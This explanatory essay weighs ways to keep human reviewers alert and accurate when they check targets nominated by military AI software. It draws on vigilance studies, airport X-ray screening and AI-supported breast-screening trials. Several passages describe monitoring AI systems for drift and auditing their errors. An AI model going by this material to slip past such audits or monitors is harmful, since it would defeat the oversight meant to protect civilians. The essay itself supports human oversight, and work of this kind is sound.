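A commander who wants reviewers to catch more mistakes can shorten their watches, plant test cases, add a second reviewer or limit the queue. Researchers have tested most of these ideas, but seldom on drone crews and hardly ever on people reviewing an AI system's targets. For the FAA, Durham, Mofle and colleagues (2020) collected 105 articles and guidelines on duty time, shift work and fatigue in *Literature Review and Annotated Bibliography*. They found plenty of research on crews of ordinary aircraft, but very little on drone operators.

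Much of the best evidence comes from airport security and breast screening, where trained people search many images for something rare. Both fields also have ways to check whether those people were right, which target review mostly lacks.

### Breaks

Klein and Feltmate report that a half-hour break could reduce or even remove the decline in detection in Mackworth's clock experiments. Much shorter pauses can help too. In 1958, H. M. Jenkins had people watch a similar clock while also pressing a button whenever a light flashed. As the session went on, they missed more of the clock's double jumps and responded to the flashes more slowly. Both declines were much smaller in a group that stopped for 30 seconds every five minutes.

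European rules make airport staff stop after 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested that limit with professional screeners in a simulated hour of work. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and the other worked straight through. Detection didn't decline in either group. The breaks reduced distress but made no difference to performance.

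One likely reason for the conflict is that a double jump lasts only a moment, whereas a bag stays on the screen. If that's right, breaks should help a crew watching a house more than a reviewer working through stored images.

The evidence doesn't settle how long a watch should be. Tvaryanas (2006), in *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control*, suggests changing drone operators after 6 to 10 hours, based largely on studies of other jobs. He also cites a recommendation to keep continuous monitoring under four hours. Both limits, like the eight-hour shift limit, are too long to prevent the early decline in vigilance.

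### Handing over the watch

Someone has to keep watching during a break, so each break requires two handovers. In the early experiment that Tvaryanas reports, air traffic controllers did worse just after taking over. The drop in performance was about half as large if the incoming controller first worked in parallel with the outgoing one, or watched and listened in.

That kind of overlap requires about 12 percent more operator hours if crews change every two hours and overlap for 15 minutes each time. Reaper crews already get a briefing and swap in one person at a time, so they have some of the benefit.

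A handover can also pass on a mistake. If the outgoing crew in Uruzgan had told a relief crew that the vehicles were "flanking", the relief crew would have heard the conclusion but not the observation behind it, which was that the vehicles had turned west. The outgoing crew could describe what the vehicles did before saying what they think it means. This would be easy to try, but nobody seems to have tested it.

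### Feedback

Mackworth also found that telling people how they were doing could reduce or remove the decline. But feedback can make people more reluctant to report rare signals, as it did in the studies Caruso and colleagues pooled. A reviewer who hears that 98 of her last 100 nominations were correct may reasonably become slower to veto the next one.

The bigger obstacle in targeting is that often nobody knows the right answer. If a unit records every destroyed truck as a success, its feedback will reward approvals whether or not they were right. Reviewers need feedback on cases with known answers, and the simplest way to get those is to plant test cases among the real ones.

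### Test items hidden in the stream

Airports plant test cases with a system called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, then notifies the screener whether she found or missed the test item. Airports do this partly so that screeners see threats more often, and partly to measure how well each screener detects them.

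Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, used these test items in a four-month study at an international airport. About one image in 45 contained a test item. 22 screeners could work for up to an hour, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The screeners on long sessions caught 85.5 percent of the test items, and those on short sessions caught 85.7 percent. Those on long sessions could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the result doesn't show that everyone can manage an hour.

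In a much larger study, *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (2024), Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 642,035 decisions on test items by 1,482 screeners. Detection fell slightly with time on task, even in sessions of no more than 25 minutes, and was slightly better in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. Both effects were small compared with the differences between individual screeners. Buser and colleagues also found that differences between people explained far more of the variation in detection than time, workload and every other measured factor combined.

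An armed force can't learn how well its own reviewers catch errors without planting some. It might find that a few reviewers miss nearly all of them, and that this is a more urgent problem than the shift lengths it has been debating.

These studies used test items to measure detection but didn't compare screeners who received them with screeners who didn't, so they can't show that planting test items helps people find real weapons. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, also warn that some projected images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. Screeners might learn to recognise the fakes instead of the weapons.

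In targeting, a planted error could be an old nomination that investigators later found to be wrong, with the place and date changed. If a reviewer approved it, somebody could attack the site. The software would have to remove every planted error after the reviewer's decision and before any order reached a weapon, and engineers would have to test that step as carefully as the weapon itself.

Designers also can't plant mistakes they haven't thought of. Reviewers who see many playgrounds planted as tests will probably get good at spotting playgrounds, but may be no better at noticing that a building's record is eight years old.

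### Letting watchers act on what they see

Psychologists have tested a different remedy on simulated drones, which is to let people act on the threats they detect. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019), the paper on the two-hour Central Florida experiment, contrasts two earlier studies. In 2005, Gunn and colleagues had people watch for threat warnings during a simulated target search lasting about 32 minutes, and detection declined over the session. In 2007, Parsons and colleagues let people use a mouse to destroy each threat after detecting it, and the decline disappeared.

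Parsons's team also had a group who could detect threats but not act on them. According to *Detection-Action Linkage in Vigilance* (2007), the people who could act detected more threats and felt less stress. Being able to act may have made the monitoring feel more purposeful. Destroying a threat may also have served as feedback, if it confirmed that the threat was real.

The design would be dangerous if a commander copied it literally. The simulated threats were enemies, so destroying them was always right, but the people in the vehicles in Uruzgan were travellers. A bored drone crew whose only satisfying action is to shoot has an incentive to shoot when it shouldn't.

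Designers could give watchers milder actions than a strike. A crew member who sees something odd could zoom in, save the clip or ask for a second aircraft. An analyst who sees a child could press a button that blocks the strike for two minutes while somebody checks. The screeners in Uruzgan could only type messages, which the crew disputed. Whether milder actions keep people alert is an open question. Holding a camera on a target by hand brought no clear benefit in the small Army test by Kelley and colleagues, but that was an extra chore unrelated to acting on a detection.

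### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer could also record what she sees before the software shows her its label. The label then can't influence her first look, and she has to notice any disagreement instead of accepting the label by default.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the closest evidence, a breast-screening study called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a set level, the case went to a meeting for discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading, which shows that combining human and machine judgments can work well when people make theirs independently. The study didn't test whether the radiologists would have done worse if they had seen the AI's result first.

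Recording a first judgment doesn't stop people from abandoning it. The students in Holbrook's study all answered before the robot spoke, and they still often changed their answers when it disagreed. But a force that kept both the first and final answers could count how often its reviewers gave up a correct judgment because of the machine.

Target review has an extra difficulty, because a reviewer knows that the software nominated every truck in her queue. To hide this, the force would have to mix in trucks that the software had not nominated. If it added 20 to 200 nominations, she could still assume that any truck was a nomination and be right 91 percent of the time. Adding 200 would mean she had to examine the trucks to tell, but it would also double her work.

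### Explanations

The Israeli experiments left open whether explanations help reviewers catch mistakes or only make them trust the machine more.

Some explanations are much easier to check than others. In breast screening, software can mark a suspicious spot on the image for the radiologist to examine. A written explanation based on a courier's phone habits is harder to check, and may be more persuasive because it sounds complete. At Minab, a statement that the site belonged to the Revolutionary Guard would only have repeated the error, but the age of the record might have exposed it.

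Researchers could test whether explanations work by showing reviewers correct and incorrect nominations, both with and without explanations. A useful explanation should reduce approvals of incorrect nominations more than approvals of correct ones.

### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first verdict

Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In Germany, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the two work independently, and a meeting or an arbitrator may settle the result. The second reader can catch what the first missed, and she can't simply agree with the first verdict if she doesn't know it.

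For targeting, the most useful product of having two reviewers may be their disagreements. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and each reviewer vetoes 70 percent of the wrong ones and 4 percent of the right ones. If their errors are independent, they will disagree about 111 nominations, including 42 wrong ones. Mistakes therefore make up 10 percent of the full list but 38 percent of the disputed cases. A senior reviewer with time for only 111 careful checks should check the disputed cases, though this would still miss the nine wrong nominations that both reviewers approve.

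In practice, reviewers' errors are seldom fully independent, so the second reviewer would help more if she had different evidence from the first, such as a new photograph or a public map.

Rank can also undermine the design. If a colonel reviews first and everyone knows that he approves almost everything, a lieutenant can usually guess his verdict even when it is hidden.

The other drawback of double reading is that it requires more skilled staff. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that a shortage of experienced breast radiologists makes it hard to sustain in several countries. Armies that bought software to manage with fewer analysts will face the same problem.

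### Limits on volume

A cap on nominations per reviewer guarantees a minimum time for each nomination. The nearest evidence again comes from airports. Buser and colleagues describe a study by Meuter and Lacherez in which screeners' detection rate for test items held steady when they worked slowly. When they handled more than 5.4 images a minute, the rate fell from 94 percent to 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30, so the share of test items they missed more than doubled.

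In Buser's own study, which used longer sessions, detection again fell with time only under a high workload, when screeners also sped up. Latscha and colleagues found the same pattern, though the effect was small. None of these researchers assigned the workload at random, so another feature of busy periods, such as the kind of baggage, might explain part of the pattern.

A cap wouldn't have helped much at the airport Buser studied, because screeners viewed only 15 percent of the images under a high workload. It might help far more in a campaign that lists a thousand targets for its first day.

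The airport figure doesn't suit target review, because a screener takes about four seconds over a bag, whereas checking a building may take hours. A force could set its own cap by planting errors among the nominations, having reviewers work at 5, 10 and 20 nominations an hour, and choosing the fastest pace that didn't hurt detection. The cap could also be too low. The Florida students made a strike decision only about once every two minutes, and their performance still declined.

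Commanders could get around a cap by bundling ten buildings into one nomination, and reviewers could do so by approving each case in ten seconds and waiting out the rest of the time. A cap gives reviewers time to examine each case, but another measure is needed to make them use it.

### Human and AI readers in Swedish breast screening

The best evidence that people and AI can review images well together comes from a randomised trial in Sweden, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The 105,934 women in the trial had their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious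 findings on the images, according to Lund University.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row of figures comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. The AI group found more cancers with no more false alarms. The difference in cancers that surfaced later was not statistically significant, but the results were enough to show that AI support was not appreciably worse.

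This result suggests that adding AI doesn't have to turn human review into a formality. But the trial compared two whole systems and didn't report how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, and catching mistakes is the ability a target reviewer needs most.

It also depended on conditions that targeting lacks, including confirmed outcomes. Sensitivity in the table is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the cancers that surfaced later, so for the AI group it is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 percent. Researchers can calculate this because missed cancers are usually diagnosed eventually. The matching figure for target review would be the number of wrong nominations vetoed, divided by that number plus the wrong ones approved. But after a strike, the evidence of a wrong approval may be buried under rubble, and the only people who know about the error may have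 no one to report it to.

Mammography cases are also more stable than targeting cases. Mammograms look much alike, and a tumour doesn't become harmless while the radiologist decides, but a truck that carries rockets one day can carry a family the next. Tumours don't change in response to screening software, whereas fighters who learn what targeting software detects will change their vehicles and set out decoys.

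The type of judgment matters too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, separates tasks in which software flags something in an image from diagnoses that a doctor has to piece together from scattered information. It finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software flags something in an image. Finding a truck in a satellite image resembles those tasks, but deciding that its driver is a courier is closer to piecing together a diagnosis.

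### Stricter review where civilians are at risk

The trial also tested giving only some examinations a second reader. Standard practice is two readings per examination, so a 44 percent cut in readings leaves an average of 1.12, which implies that about 12 percent of examinations in the AI group got a second reader. An armed force could similarly send target nominations near homes, schools or hospitals to a second reviewer and a specialist in civilian harm.

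Using a risk score to assign second readers works only if the score finds the right cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the older version of one such model gave its top score to 87 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer version to 94 percent. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45 percent of the cancers that surfaced between screenings. If only cases with the top score got a second reader, more than half of the cancers that the first readers failed to find would not get one. Some of those tumours may have been invisible at the time, so extra readers wouldn't have found them all.

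The same weakness would be serious in targeting. If the database lists a school as a military site, the software may rate the risk to civilians as low, and the school would get the quick review. A force could reduce the problem by estimating civilian risk from a separate source, such as recent imagery or a public map, and by fully reviewing a random sample of the nominations rated low-risk to see how often the score was wrong.

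### Watching the system instead of the targets

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues against relying on individual vetoes as the main safeguard. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, he imagines soldiers who have been warned about a white van and then see one. They have to judge it by cues such as how and when it moves. He argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and that if they aren't, a tired and frightened person's intuition isn't reliable either.

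One proposal is that commanders should decide in advance how to weigh missed threats against civilian deaths, and build that decision into the software. Operators would stop second-guessing individual targets and watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a gradual shift in what it attacks.

The trade-off needs a policy, but operators often have information that the system lacks. For example, a reviewer may have just heard from an aid group that its driver uses a white van. A choice between systematic cues and unreliable intuition leaves out this kind of evidence. Even with the same information, people may make different mistakes from software, so a second opinion can help even when the second judge is no better than the first.

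The proposal also creates a vigilance task, probably a worse one than reviewing individual nominations. If 5 percent of nominations are wrong, someone who reviews 200 a day encounters about ten mistakes, while the whole system might fail once a year. Watching a dashboard for that failure is like the task Mackworth's observers had, but with a far rarer signal.

Santoro would presumably answer that his operators work with "assistive technology", and software can indeed monitor for drift without the boredom that affects people. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers ran Google's mammography AI on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care. The data differed enough from earlier data that they had to reset the AI's threshold. They found this by comparing statistics, which is a much better way to detect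 drift than having a person watch a screen.

An armed force could monitor some drift in the same way. If the share of homes among nominated buildings doubles in a week, a computer can raise an alarm at once. Finding a rise in the error rate takes longer, because people have to work out which nominations were wrong.

Suppose the software nominates 200 targets a day, auditors thoroughly recheck 20 of them, and the error rate doubles from its usual 5 percent. Over the next ten days, the auditors will recheck 200 nominations and can expect to find 20 errors instead of 10. If an alarm is set to go off at 16 errors, it will detect the doubling about six times in seven. When the error rate has not changed, it will go off less than one time in 20. By the end of the ten days, the software will have made about 100 more wrong nominations than usual.

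A system that has been wrong from the start may never set off an alarm that detects drift, because its performance doesn't change. Statistical audits could also miss an error like the outdated record at Minab, since one wrong entry among thousands would barely change any statistic. A force needs these audits, but they can't replace a person who checks each building before an attack, which the law already requires attackers to do as far as feasible.

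### The evidence compared

In this table, strength means how well the research supports the design in the setting where researchers tested it. Closeness means how much that setting resembles target review.

| Design | Strength | Closeness | Main setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short breaks | Moderate for brief signals; weak for images that stay on screen | Low | Clock watching, X-ray screening |
| Overlapping handovers | Weak | Medium | Air traffic control |
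| Feedback | Moderate, but may discourage vetoes | Low | Laboratory |
| Planted test items, to measure detection | Strong | Medium | Airports |
| Planted test items, to improve detection | Weak | Medium | Airports |
| Acting on detections | Weak | Medium | Simulated drones |
| Own judgment first | Weak | Low | Breast screening |
| Explanations | Weak | High | Israeli military personnel |
| Independent second reviewer | Moderate | Low | Breast screening |
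| Caps on volume | Moderate | Medium | Airports |
| Extra review by risk score | Strong for cancer; none for civilian risk | Low | Breast screening |
| System-level monitoring | Weak | Low | Breast screening |

No design rates highly in both columns. Planted test items are the best place to start because a force could use them to test nearly all the other designs on its own reviewers.

### What a force could log

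- **Planted errors caught**, by hour of the shift, length of the queue and minutes since the last handover.
- **Override rate**, counted separately for planted errors and real nominations. A reviewer who rejects at random will have the same rate for both.
- **Time per decision**, along with which images and records the reviewer opened.
- **First and final answers**, if reviewers record a judgment before seeing the label.
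- **Where the nomination came from**, including the software version and the age of the underlying record.

A unit could learn something useful from these logs fairly soon. If 20 reviewers each handled 200 cases in an eight-hour shift, and each reviewer's cases included four planted errors, the unit would collect about ten results a day for each hour of the shift. Within a week it could estimate the share of errors caught in any given hour to within about ten percentage points. It would need about a month to tell reliably whether that share falls from 80 percent in the first hour to 70 percent in the last.
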